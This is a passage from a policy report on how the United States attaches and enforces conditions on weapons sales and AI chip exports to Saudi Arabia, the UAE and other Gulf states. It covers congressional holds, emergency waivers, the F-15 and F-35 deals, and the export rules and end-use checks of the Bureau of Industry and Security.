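The leading Gulf example began in 1981, when Reagan proposed selling AWACS radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia. The House objected, but the Senate let the sale proceed after Reagan made written commitments about its terms. In 1985 Congress passed a law requiring the President to certify, before any aircraft left, that those commitments had been met. This requirement may help explain why officials worried in 1986 that news of the Saudi bombs sent to Iraq would endanger delivery of the aircraft.

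That condition was strong because the certification was due while the United States still had the aircraft. The certifications on civilian harm that Congress required in 2018 were weaker because the State Department stopped submitting them once American refuelling had ended.

### The emergency of May 2019

Lawmakers of both parties began holding up munitions for Saudi Arabia and the UAE in 2017 as reports of civilian deaths in Yemen increased, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The holds continued through 2018, when Senator Bob Menendez, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, held up guided munitions for both countries. The killing of Jamal Khashoggi that October hardened opposition to the sales.

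The Trump administration bypassed the holds with an emergency clause in the AECA. If the President, or the Secretary of State acting for him, declares that an emergency requires an immediate sale in the interests of national security, the government does not have to wait 30 days, but it must give Congress a detailed justification. The act does not define an emergency or limit the value of the sales, whereas the separate waiver in the Foreign Assistance Act allows no more than $500 million of cash sales to one country in a year.

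On 24 May 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo used the emergency waiver clause for 22 sales to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan, worth about $8.1 billion, citing the threat from Iran. Middle East Eye reported that lawmakers had placed holds on 15 of them. The package included an agreement to make parts of Paveway guided bombs in Saudi Arabia, which would give the kingdom some ability to produce weapons that Congress was trying to withhold.

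An emergency declaration removes the waiting period but does not stop Congress from voting. On 20 June the Senate passed resolutions against all 22 sales. Sampathkumar (2019) reports a vote of 53 to 45, with some Republicans joining the Democrats. In July the House passed three of the resolutions, which covered guided bombs and related technology for both Gulf states. President Trump vetoed all three on 24 July, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes five days later.

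If the same 98 senators had voted on the override, opponents of the sales would have needed 66 votes, 13 more than they had in June. The override vote also came 66 days after Pompeo's emergency declaration, so even with the normal 30-day wait, the administration could have signed the contracts before Congress finished. The declaration's main effect was to end the holds, which had delayed some munitions for up to two years.

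### What the inspector general found

The State Department's inspector general, Steve Linick, examined the declaration at the request of the House Foreign Affairs Committee's chairman. His staff finished their inquiries in December 2019. Trump dismissed Linick in May 2020, as the report neared completion. Pompeo denied that he had arranged the dismissal because of Linick's investigations, according to Axios' *IG report* (2020). The inspector general's office published the report, *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020), that August.

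The review found that Pompeo had followed the AECA's emergency procedure. It also found that the law lets the secretary decide what counts as an emergency (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020), and noted that three earlier administrations had used the same power. It did not establish that Iran's conduct required these particular sales to go ahead at once.

The inspector general's review criticized State for not fully assessing the risk to civilians from the guided munitions in the package, or how to reduce it. Lawmakers had held the munitions back because of civilian deaths, and State overrode them without properly examining their concern. The day before the review was published, State told reporters that the inspector general had found no wrongdoing in its use of the emergency powers. This was a fair account of that finding, but it left out the criticism about civilian risk.

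The inspector general also found a gap in congressional review that did not depend on emergency waivers. Since January 2017, State had approved 4,221 transfers involving Saudi Arabia and the UAE, worth an estimated $11.2 billion, that fell below the thresholds at which it had to notify Congress. They averaged about $2.7 million, so many were probably routine orders for parts and services. But some were for components of guided munitions, and Congress had placed holds on the same kinds of components in larger sales, according to a passage of the review quoted by Defense Daily. A hold could therefore delay a large order of bombs while parts for similar bombs continued to reach the buyer.

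The review's one recommendation is classified. The State Department also blacked out parts of the public version, citing executive privilege, the President's right to keep some internal deliberations secret. CNN (2020) obtained an unredacted copy and reported that the deletions hid how many of the emergency transfers had taken place. That number would have helped readers judge the emergency declaration, which was useful only if it sped up deliveries.

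### The Emirati promise on Sudan

In 2024 two Democrats, Senator Chris Van Hollen and Representative Sara Jacobs, used the threat of a vote to obtain a new promise from the UAE. They accused the country of arming the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that had been fighting Sudan's army since April 2023. In November they filed resolutions to block arms sales to the UAE. In a letter to President Biden, they asked for written assurances that the UAE was not giving the RSF "materiel support" and would not do so in future.

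Brett McGurk, the White House coordinator for the Middle East, replied on 18 December that the UAE had assured the administration it "is not now transferring any weapons to the RSF" and would not start, according to the Sudan Tribune (2025). That assurance was narrower than the lawmakers' request, because "materiel support" could also include vehicles, fuel and other supplies. McGurk promised to report by 17 January 2025, three days before Biden left office, on whether the assurances were credible. Van Hollen warned that he would try again to block sales if the UAE broke its word, Al-Monitor (2024) reported.

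On 24 January Van Hollen and Jacobs announced that the UAE was still arming the RSF, citing a briefing from the Biden administration and recent press reports (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Van Hollen Confirm UAE Providing Weapons to RSF in Sudan*, 2025). An Emirati official denied the claim (The New Arab, *US lawmakers find UAE provides weapons to Sudan RSF; UAE denies this*).

The government's evidence remains secret, but Just Security lists several public findings that support the lawmakers:

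- In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned seven Emirati companies for supplying the RSF with weapons and money.
- In April France 24 reported that someone had recovered Bulgarian mortar rounds, originally exported to the UAE, from an RSF supply convoy.
- In May Amnesty International concluded that the UAE had almost certainly re-exported Chinese guided bombs and howitzers to Sudan.

This is strong evidence that weapons reached the RSF through the UAE, but weaker evidence that the government broke its December promise, because a recovered shell does not show when it left the UAE, and a company might have acted without official approval. The briefing matters more on this point. Van Hollen later told the Senate that the United States had determined that the UAE was "continuing to provide weapons".

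None of the weapons in these findings was American, so passing them to the RSF would not break the promises in a US sale contract. The December assurance covered such transfers, but it was a political commitment, and the AECA sets no penalty for breaking one. McGurk set a date for judging whether the UAE had complied, which most Gulf conditions lacked. The published parts of his letter include no consequence for non-compliance, and the administration that gave the undertaking left office within days of the deadline.

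In March 2025, Van Hollen and Jacobs reintroduced a bill to bar US arms sales to the UAE until it stopped supporting the RSF, according to the Office of Sen. Chris Van Hollen's *Van Hollen, Jacobs Reintroduce Bill to Prohibit US Arms Sales to UAE*. The bill would have made the assurance a legally binding condition, but it would have needed Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

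### The votes of June 2025

In May 2025 the administration decided to send formal notice of more than $1 billion in Emirati sales without finishing the committee review. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the decision broke with years of practice (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks Blasts Trump Administration for Bypassing Congress on UAE Arms Sale*). No law had ever required the administration to wait for the committees, so this time it could bypass them without declaring an emergency. Meeks and Jacobs introduced resolutions to block the sales on 15 May (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Committee Ranking Member Meeks, Jacobs Introduce Joint Resolutions*, 2025). House procedure gave them no way to force the resolutions out of the Republican-controlled committee.

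Senators could force votes on arms sales, and they held two on 11 June. They voted 56 to 39 against stopping a $1.9 billion sale of armed drones to Qatar, and by the same margin against stopping a $1.6 billion sale of helicopters and other equipment to the UAE, according to Reuters' *US Senate rejects bids to block arms sales to Qatar, UAE* (2025). Both votes were on motions to discharge, which needed a simple majority. Opponents of the sales fell well short of that, and much further short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

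Sudan was a secondary argument in the debate. In the Congressional Record's *Motion to Discharge--S.J. Res. 54* (2025), Senator Chris Murphy asked colleagues to vote against business as usual with governments that he said were enriching the President. He pointed to an Emirati-backed firm's use of the Trump family's cryptocurrency in a $2 billion investment, and to the luxury jet that Qatar was giving Trump. He also called the resolutions "imperfect vehicles" and said both countries were important partners. Van Hollen cited the broken assurance as a further reason to stop the Emirati sale.

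This approach may have lost votes. Chris Coons, a Democrat, shared Murphy's view of Trump's conduct but voted against both resolutions. In his office's *Senator Coons Statement on Joint Resolution of Disapproval Vote* (2025), he objects that they targeted other countries instead of holding Trump accountable. Coons might have supported a resolution focused only on Sudan, but one more Democratic vote would not have changed the result.

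### Emergency waivers during the war with Iran

The administration used the emergency clause again in 2026. On 19 March, less than three weeks into the war with Iran, Secretary of State Marco Rubio waived the review period for four sales to the UAE and one each to Kuwait and Jordan. The Emirati sales covered a system for shooting down small drones, a long-range radar to work with the THAAD missile-defence system, air-to-air missiles, and munitions for F-16 fighters. Rubio had used the clause earlier that month for a sale of bombs to Israel.

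The case for an emergency was much stronger than in 2019, because a Gulf government using up its interceptors against Iranian attacks has good reason to want more without a 30-day delay. The case was weaker for some of the other weapons. F-16 munitions can include bombs for attacking ground targets, and a large new radar may take so long to build that 30 days would make little difference.

The waivers also show that a hold does little to stop a sale. The committees' custom of reviewing sales in advance still existed in March 2026, and the Congressional Research Service describes it as current practice. But by then the administration had shown that it could ignore the custom in peacetime and waive the formal notice period in war. Legis1, summarising the Service's May update, concludes that Congress has almost no practical means of preventing this.

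On 17 September the State Department approved Saudi Arabia's largest request of the year, 48 F-35 fighters for $24.3 billion. The sale would make the kingdom the first Arab country to own the aircraft. It still had to go through the normal 30-day congressional review, according to Al-Monitor's *Trump administration approves $24B sale of F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia* (2026). Morganbesser (2026), in *Saudi Arabia notches win with F-35 sale*, expected opposition in Congress.

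By early December there was no sign of a vote on the jets or on the $5 billion of bombs and guidance kits that the State Department had approved two weeks earlier than the jets. If Congress received formal notice of the jets when the sale was announced, the review period ended in mid-October. Congress could still pass a law blocking the sale or attaching conditions to it at any time before the aircraft are delivered. Fighters take years to build, so opponents have far more time to act than they would with munitions from existing stocks.

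### How many sales Congress has stopped

Congress has never permanently stopped a Gulf arms sale with a resolution of disapproval. Nor has it stopped one to any other buyer this way, although members have introduced 274 such resolutions since 1974, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet*. The main attempts on Gulf sales ended as follows:

| Year | Proposed sale | Action in Congress | Result |
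|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Radar aircraft and fighter equipment for Saudi Arabia | House objected; Senate vote failed | Sale proceeded with commitments that Congress later wrote into law |
| 1986 | Missiles for Saudi Arabia | Both chambers voted to block; override failed by one vote | Reagan dropped the Stingers; the rest went ahead |
| 2017 | Guided-munitions technology for Saudi Arabia | Senate rejected a motion to discharge | Not blocked |
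| 2019 | 22 sales to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan | Holds on 15; both chambers voted to block some; override failed | Delayed, then approved under the emergency clause |
| 2020 | Armed drones, munitions and F-35s for the UAE | Senate rejected two motions to discharge | Not blocked |
| 2021 | Air-to-air missiles for Saudi Arabia | Attempt to block failed | Not blocked |
| 2025 | Drones for Qatar; helicopters for the UAE | Senate rejected two motions to discharge | Not blocked |

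Only the 1986 sale shrank after a vote. Holds have delayed more sales than votes have, but the reviews are confidential, so nobody outside the committees can count the holds reliably. The best-documented holds covered 15 sales in the 2019 package, some of which may have been for Jordan. In 2022, Menendez called for a freeze on most Saudi sales over the kingdom's decision to cut oil production.

These counts probably understate Congress's influence. The Congressional Research Service notes that strong opposition during consultations has changed the timing and contents of some sales, and may have persuaded presidents not to propose others. This influence depends on the administration wanting to avoid a conflict with the committees. It was of little use to Van Hollen and Jacobs in 2025, when the administration was willing to face their opposition and had enough votes to defeat it.

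## Controls that continue after delivery: fighter jets, software and spare parts

A fighter jet needs American parts, software and technicians for decades after delivery. The buyer has to request items such as new engine parts, so the United States keeps some control over the jet even when nobody is inspecting it. By contrast, a buyer can move a crate of missiles without telling anyone.

### How the supplier keeps control

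Some of these controls are conditions of sale. Under the *End Use Monitoring (EUM)* chapter of DSCA's manual, US officials can keep a weapon in American custody, monitor it electronically or test it frequently. They decide on these measures sale by sale, and the buyer pays for them. Contract notes can also restrict how a buyer transports, stores or uses a weapon that otherwise gets only routine monitoring.

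The United States can keep control of some weapons by holding them back after a sale. When it sold F-15 fighters to Saudi Arabia in 1978, it planned to keep two extra jets at home and send them only to replace jets lost in training or routine operations, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AWACS Sale*. The Saudis could not add those two to their fleet in a crisis.

If a Gulf state has signed a communications security agreement with the United States, dedicated American custodians track its encryption equipment. Otherwise, US military staff at the embassy do.

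Other controls come from the buyer's practical needs. DSCA's *Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2026), the notice of the $3 billion F-15 support package, lists spare parts, the repair of components sent back to the United States, and classified software. A modern fighter also needs mission data, the library of signals its computers use to recognise enemy radars and missiles. The library needs updating as opponents change their equipment.

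Withdrawing each kind of support would probably have these effects:

| Control | How Washington could withdraw it | Cost to the buyer | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| American custody | Refuse to release the weapon | Cannot use it at all | Blame if the buyer is attacked without it |
| Encryption | Stop supplying current keys | Loses secure links with US forces | Loses the same links |
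| Software and mission data | Stop updates | Jets still fly but recognise new threats less well | A weaker partner in joint operations |
| Contractors | Order them home or end their licences | Repairs slow down within weeks | Lost business, and less knowledge of the buyer's fleet |
| Spare parts | Stop shipments | Fleet shrinks as stocks run out | Lost sales, and a buyer looking for other suppliers |

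Cutting off spare parts could take a long time to work. Suppose an air force has 80 working jets and six months of spare parts, and loses the use of five jets a month once the parts run out. It would still have half its fleet 14 months after the last shipment. A government that expected a cut-off could extend that period by stockpiling parts.

### The F-15s at Tabuk

President Jimmy Carter's 1978 proposal to sell Saudi Arabia 60 F-15s alarmed Israel's supporters in Congress, and the Senate let the sale proceed by only 54 votes to 44. To reassure them, Saudi Arabia accepted terms that went beyond the usual promises:

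- **Basing.** JINSA, an American research group that favours close military ties with Israel, quotes a US official's account of the assurance. The jets would be "not at Tabuk, but at Dhahran, Taif and possibly at Riyadh or Khamis Mushait". Tabuk is an air base about 150 kilometres from Israel.
- **Range.** The jets would not have conformal fuel tanks, which fit against the body of the aircraft and let it carry extra fuel and a full load of weapons together.
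- **Transfer.** Saudi Arabia was ready to guarantee that it would never pass the jets to another Arab state for use against Israel, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Congress, according to Time's *Mutual Interests*.

King Khalid also wrote to Carter that the planes "are being acquired for defense", according to a document in the Reagan Library. Like any promise about purpose, this was hard to verify. The basing and range terms were much easier to check, because satellite photographs could show where the jets were and anyone on the base could see the fuel tanks.

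The limit on range did not last. In 1980 senior Carter officials refused a Saudi request for bomb racks "for now" but left the question of the fuel tanks open, according to the Office of the Historian's *Saudi Arabia*, a State Department collection of documents. *Saudi Saber Rattling* (Knights 2003) reports that the first shipment of jets in 1981 included a few of the tanks. In 1992 the United States sold Saudi Arabia 72 F-15S jets, a more advanced model, under the same restrictions. In the mid-1990s it sold the Saudis fuel tanks with attachment points for weapons, equipment it had agreed to withhold.

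The basing limit lasted until March 2003, when Saudi Arabia moved 50 F-15Ss to Tabuk as the United States went to war in Iraq. The stated reason was to protect American special forces entering Iraq from north-western Saudi Arabia. According to Knights, US Central Command relied on Saudi bases and agreed to a temporary move. After the invasion, Riyadh resisted American and Israeli pressure to withdraw the jets from Tabuk, and in October it held exercises near the Gulf of Aqaba.

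Other accounts describe a permanent American concession. JINSA says Washington ended the restriction in return for permission to fly aircraft and missiles over the kingdom. DefenceTalk's *U.S. Agrees to Permanent F-15 Deployment at Tabuk*, a news service report from December 2003, cites US officials who said the administration had told Congress of the change early that year. The officials mentioned a letter from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and said the Saudis could now base the jets anywhere in the kingdom.

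Saudi Arabia broke no promise if the administration lifted the limit before the move. If Central Command agreed only to a short stay, the kingdom broke its assurance by remaining, and Washington then accepted the result. Knights wrote two months before the news report and may not have known about the letter. The officials' version is more specific, but they had a reason to present a Saudi refusal to leave as an American decision. The basing promise was loosely defined. Knights calls it both a restriction on the sale and part of a set of "tacit agreements".

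None of these accounts mentions a penalty. There was a reasonable military argument for letting the matter go, since Knights thought the Saudi air force had too few crews, and too many other demands on its tankers, to threaten Israel seriously. He expected the dispute to make future sales harder, but Saudi Arabia later acquired the F-15SA, one of the most advanced versions of the aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Says US Will Sell F-35s to Saudi Arabia*.

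The Tabuk case shows unusually clearly that detecting where weapons are is different from enforcing limits on them. Washington knew where the jets were and could have withdrawn the more than 1,000 Boeing contract employees who supported the fleet. But it needed Saudi bases and airspace just when the kingdom wanted the limit lifted.

### The Emirati F-35s

The UAE signed letters of agreement for F-35s on 19 January 2021, the day before President Biden took office. The letters covered up to 50 of the stealth fighters for $10.4 billion, 18 armed drones for $2.97 billion and $10 billion of munitions, according to *United Arab Emirates Embassy in Washington, DC Statement on Letters of Agreement* (2021). They also set out costs, technical specifications and expected delivery dates. Because delivery was still years away, the new administration could press for further terms.

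Those terms were never published, but reports at the time describe two kinds. One kind concerned China. Reuters, in *UAE told the U.S. it will suspend talks on F-35 jets* (2021), reported that American worries about the UAE's relationship with Beijing, including its use of 5G equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, had slowed the sale. American officials probably feared that a phone network near an air base could help China collect information about the jet. The other kind restricted how and where the UAE could use the aircraft, and Emirati officials complained that Washington insisted on these limits, according to TRT World (2021).

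On 14 December 2021 the UAE suspended the F-35 talks. *UAE suspends discussions with US on F-35 sale over sovereignty concerns* (Karam, 2021) and other outlets reported three reasons from an unnamed Emirati official: technical requirements, "sovereign operational restrictions" and a reassessment of costs and benefits. The embassy's public statement was milder. According to *UAE says it’s suspending F-35 talks with the US* (Gulf Business, 2021), the embassy mentioned technological advances, regional changes and new priorities, and left open a return to the talks.

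The objection has some merit, because a government that pays $10.4 billion for fighter jets expects to decide which missions they fly, and a rule on phone networks affects far more than one air base. American officials also had a legitimate concern, because the F-35 becomes less valuable to every country that flies it if opponents learn how to detect it.

The day after the suspension, Washington said it was ready to proceed with the sale, according to Israel Hayom's *US ready to move forward with F-35 fighter jet sale to UAE* (2021). Charles Wald, a retired US Air Force general, later gave a different account in JINSA's *Ex-General Says Saudis Unlikely to Leak F-35 Tech*, saying the United States told the UAE that it would not get the jet because China might obtain the technology. The accounts differ on who ended the deal, though setting terms that a buyer will not accept has much the same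 effect as refusing to sell. The UAE still had no F-35s when President Trump announced in November 2025 that he would sell them to Saudi Arabia.

The unpublished conditions therefore had a consequence, which few other Gulf conditions did. The two governments failed to agree before the first delivery, so the UAE did not have to break a promise and Washington did not have to prove a violation.

### The Saudi F-35s

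Saudi Arabia has closer ties to the US military than it had in 1978, but selling it F-35s raises the same concern about China that troubled the Emirati sale. A few days before Trump's announcement, *US officials raise concerns over Saudi Arabia's bid for F-35 jets* (Ward, 2025) relayed a New York Times report that Pentagon intelligence had warned China could acquire the aircraft's technology through the sale. Three House Democrats, Krishnamoorthi, Courtney and Norcross, urged the strictest scrutiny in a letter to the administration. They pointed out that the United States had removed Turkey, a NATO ally, from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles.

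Wald thought the Saudis were unlikely to hand the technology to China and was more concerned about Chinese spying. If he is right, the security of the bases would matter more than the standard promise not to transfer the jets, which would not be enough because China could steal the technology without Saudi consent. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Any Saudi F-35 sale must safeguard Israel’s military edge, expert tells 'Post'*, the Defense Intelligence Agency examined Chinese access to Saudi military sites and questioned whether the kingdom could secure the jet's most sensitive systems.

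Besides the 48 jets, the package that the State Department approved in September 2026 includes encryption equipment, electronic warfare support, training and logistics, according to Anadolu Agency's *Israel seeks ‘compensation’ from US following Saudi F-35 deal*. Much of this is support that Washington could later withhold. The political conditions are far less clear:

| Possible condition | Who raised it | What was public by early December 2026 |
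|---|---|---|
| Removing some Chinese telecoms equipment from sensitive sites | US intelligence analysts | Analysts studied whether Riyadh would agree; no report that it had |
| Limiting contact with Chinese military and intelligence staff | US intelligence analysts | The same |
| Establishing normal relations with Israel | Israel and some Republicans | No report that Washington required it |
| Keeping the jets away from bases near Israel | A precedent from the 1978 F-15 sale | No reported limit |
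| Preserving Israel's military advantage | A US law of 2008 | State says the sale will not alter the regional balance; no specific measures reported |

Israel asked Trump to make the F-35 sale conditional on Saudi Arabia normalizing relations with Israel, but did not oppose the sale outright, Axios' *U.S. will sell Saudi Arabia advanced F-35 fighter jets, Trump says* (2025) reported. Some Republican lawmakers shared Israel's concern, and the pro-Israel lobbying group AIPAC campaigned against a sale without that condition, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump says US will sell F-35 fighter jets to Saudi Arabia* (2025). After the approval, Israel planned to seek weapons as compensation, including bombs for deeply buried targets, which suggests it no longer expected to stop the sale.

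Some restrictions may be in contract notes that the Pentagon does not publish, so outsiders cannot tell whether Saudi Arabia has accepted terms that the UAE rejected or whether Washington has stopped asking for them.

The sale of fighter jets to Saudi Arabia can legally go ahead unless Congress blocks it, which Congress had not done by early December. Defense News' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026) and The National's *Trump administration clears way for sale of F-35 fighter jets* (2026) instead describe the sale as still needing approval from Congress. The State Department's approval was not a contract, so American negotiators can still write terms on Chinese equipment or basing into the Letter of Offer and Acceptance before Saudi Arabia signs it. That would be much easier than adding them after the jets arrive.

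### Maintenance as leverage over Yemen

Saudi Arabia's dependence on American maintenance for its F-15s gave the United States a possible means of pressure during the Yemen war. Washington could have threatened to stop providing parts and technicians unless the coalition changed how it chose its targets. It could have done so without an inspector witnessing a strike or an official finding a legal violation.

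The best evidence of this dependence predates the war. Knights reports that the Saudi air force had spent more than $2.6 billion on F-15 maintenance since 1993, and that the fleet fell into disrepair in 2001 after the kingdom sharply cut its spending on contractors. Because this was a Saudi budget decision, it shows how losing support affects the aircraft, but not whether the threat of losing it would change Saudi policy. The kingdom has since bought newer jets and may have trained more of its own mechanics.

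The United States kept selling maintenance support to Saudi Arabia and the UAE during the war in Yemen. By GAO's figures, equipment maintenance accounted for about $7.6 billion of their Foreign Military Sales agreements in fiscal years 2015 to 2021. None of the pauses GAO describes cut off the parts or contractors that kept Saudi jets flying. The end of American refuelling in 2018 is the clearest case of the United States withdrawing a continuing service, and it did not affect maintenance of the jets.

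The coalition kept hitting civilians for years, and Saudi commanders had little reason to expect the United States to stop supplying spare parts, since no investigation into misuse had paused a Foreign Military Sale in the decade to 2022. Supporters of the leverage argument can answer that a threat may work without being carried out, and that private warnings would leave little public trace.

Washington had good reasons to be cautious about cutting off maintenance. The F-15s that bombed Yemen could also shoot down drones heading for Saudi cities, and a shortage of parts would affect both tasks. Withholding only equipment for attacking ground targets would have done less harm to Saudi air defense, but it would have been closer to a pause on bombs than to a maintenance cut-off. Washington also wanted to keep using Saudi bases, the same interest that had weakened its position over Tabuk.

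### Sovereignty and other suppliers

Support that Washington can stop at its discretion puts a buyer's defence at risk, because a later administration could withdraw it in the middle of a war. The Saudi government did accept some limits in 1978. Crown Prince Fahd told Time that American sales always came with guarantees against transfer and that his country honoured them. But a promise not to transfer the jets restricts a government less than a rule about which of its own air bases it may use.

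Strict conditions can also lead buyers to choose other suppliers. When Britain sold Saudi Arabia Tornado fighter-bombers, the Heritage Foundation's *The Saudi and Kuwaiti Arms Deals* predicted that London would almost certainly not ban them from Tabuk. The paper described the Tornado as a greater threat to Israel than the F-15, which was then mainly an air-to-air fighter. Ezer Weizman, a former commander of the Israeli air force, suggested that Israel may have been wrong to oppose further F-15 sales. The effort to control Saudi air power may have given the kingdom a better bomber with fewer restrictions.

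The UAE made a similar move in December 2021, when it ordered 80 French Rafale fighters for €14 billion days before suspending the F-35 talks. The Soufan Center's *UAE Balks at F-35 Purchase as Chinese Influence in Gulf Looms Large* (2021) interpreted the order as pressure on Washington to drop its remaining conditions. Four years later, the UAE still had not secured the F-35s. The Rafale is capable but lacks the F-35's stealth, and the UAE continued to call the United States its preferred supplier of advanced equipment.

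## Conditions on AI chips exported to the Gulf

Companies link thousands of advanced AI chips in data centres to train and run AI models. The United States restricts exports of these chips mainly to keep China from using them for military and intelligence work. The seller is a private company, usually Nvidia, which applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) if it needs an export licence. A chip export therefore resembles a direct commercial sale of weapons more than a Foreign Military Sale. It involves no Letter of Offer and Acceptance, Golden Sentry inspection or 30-day review by Congress.

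### The terms for G42 and Humain

The UAE signed an AI cooperation framework with the United States in May 2025, and Saudi Arabia concluded its own AI partnership with Washington the same year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 says both countries can invest in American chips "under strong security conditions", but does not list the conditions. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) is more specific about money, saying that the UAE promised to make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States.

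In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved AI chip exports to G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not spell out. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported that BIS was "engaging" with the companies about the requirements and would monitor compliance. Some details may still have been undecided when the department announced the approvals.

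Commerce has published more about its conditions for selling chips to China than to the Gulf. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. There are good reasons to keep a data centre's locks and network defences secret, but those reasons do not apply to a reporting deadline or a rule on who may rent the chips.

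### Licence-free chips for the UAE

On 10 July 2026 BIS loosened the terms for the UAE. Under the new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), these buyers can receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and Core42, two Emirati AI companies
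- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

Anyone else in the UAE still needs a licence, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Other companies can apply to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser.

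The rule sets no limit on how many chips an approved buyer can receive. It may also leave G42's later purchases free of the November 2025 conditions, unless the company accepted the same duties in a separate agreement. The Commerce Department attached those conditions to an approval for a set number of chips, and licence conditions do not apply to chips that need no licence.

G42 and Core42's approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS announces otherwise, and if they have not become US companies by then, they must apply again. BIS does not explain in the rule what becoming a US company would involve.

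The rule does not mention Saudi Arabia, so Humain still depends on licences.

### The new limit on renting to Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could often rent one in another country. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

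The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows that exemption. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such a customer also needs a licence, and those that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS decides applications case by case and exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

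The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed that accounts for the precision of its calculations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100, launched in 2022, scores about 15,800 by Nvidia's published specifications, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A GB300 scores at least twice as much, so a Chinese customer would reach the threshold with fewer than 400, about 1 percent of the number approved for Humain. BIS adds together linked data centres that function as one, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across them.

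This limit on renting also covers the UAE's approved buyers. It is in part 744 of BIS's regulations, which restricts exports for particular uses and users, and the July rule kept those buyers subject to that part.

The main terms in early December 2026 were:

| Term | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Need for a licence | None for approved buyers | Humain needs one |
| Quantity | No limit in the July rule | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents in the November 2025 approval |
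| Security and reporting duties | Required of G42 in 2025; details unpublished | Required of Humain; details unpublished |
| Renting to Chinese companies | Licence needed above the threshold | Same |
| Chinese equipment in or near data centres | No published term | No published term |

The last row covers the same concern that complicated the talks on selling F-35s to the UAE. G42 and Humain may have privately accepted limits on Chinese equipment.

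### Who checks the chips

BIS verifies exports through end-use checks, which work much like the State Department's Blue Lantern programme. Specialists study shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to pick out risky shipments. An export control officer, usually based at a US embassy or consulate, then visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and used as intended. BIS rates the result favourable, unfavourable or unverified. A result is unverified when, for example, the buyer refuses access or the officer cannot find the goods. After an unfavourable or unverified result, staff are supposed to put the company on a watch list or refer the case to investigators.

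In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, 1,786 of them after shipment. Export control officers did about 88 percent of the checks, or roughly 1,620, compared with more than 1,400 in 60 countries the year before. The BIS annual report gives no separate figures for AI chips or for the Gulf.

There were only 11 such officers abroad in 2025, according to the findings of a House bill reproduced on congress.wiki. That is about 147 checks per officer, or three a week, and officers often cover several countries. BIS has an officer based in the UAE, which makes visits there easier than in the dozens of countries with no assigned officer. The same person may have to check oilfield equipment, aircraft parts and chips.

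Staffing may improve, since BIS reports a large increase in enforcement personnel in 2026, though it doesn't give a number for officers abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $239 million for defence-related work, about twice the 2024 amount, and called end-use checks a critical element of the bureau's efforts. Congress may have provided less. BIS had already grown from 403 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, but GAO found that it had no long-term workforce plan.

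The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found problems with checks in China and Hong Kong that more officers would not solve. In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 shipments there for checking after delivery, out of almost 1.8 million exports, or about one in 10,000. Of the 642 checks it opened over five years, 99 were still open when the auditors looked. Officers had never carried out 23 of these. They had carried out most of the other 76, but staff had not finished the paperwork, and half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. These delays left 13 companies with bad results off the watch list.

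BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The bureau's case system cannot alert managers to overdue checks, so they have to look through the cases one by one. BIS accepted both of the inspector general's recommendations for closer supervision.

The audit does not show how often BIS checks chips in the Gulf, because China is harder to inspect than the UAE and most of those 1.8 million exports were not advanced chips. But the same bureau and case system handle checks everywhere, so an overdue visit to a data centre in Abu Dhabi could also go unnoticed.

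There is also no public sign that independent auditors have to examine G42 or Humain. The companies presumably have to report on their chips, but unless someone checks those reports against the machines, they are no better evidence than a buyer's own count of its missiles.

### Location verification

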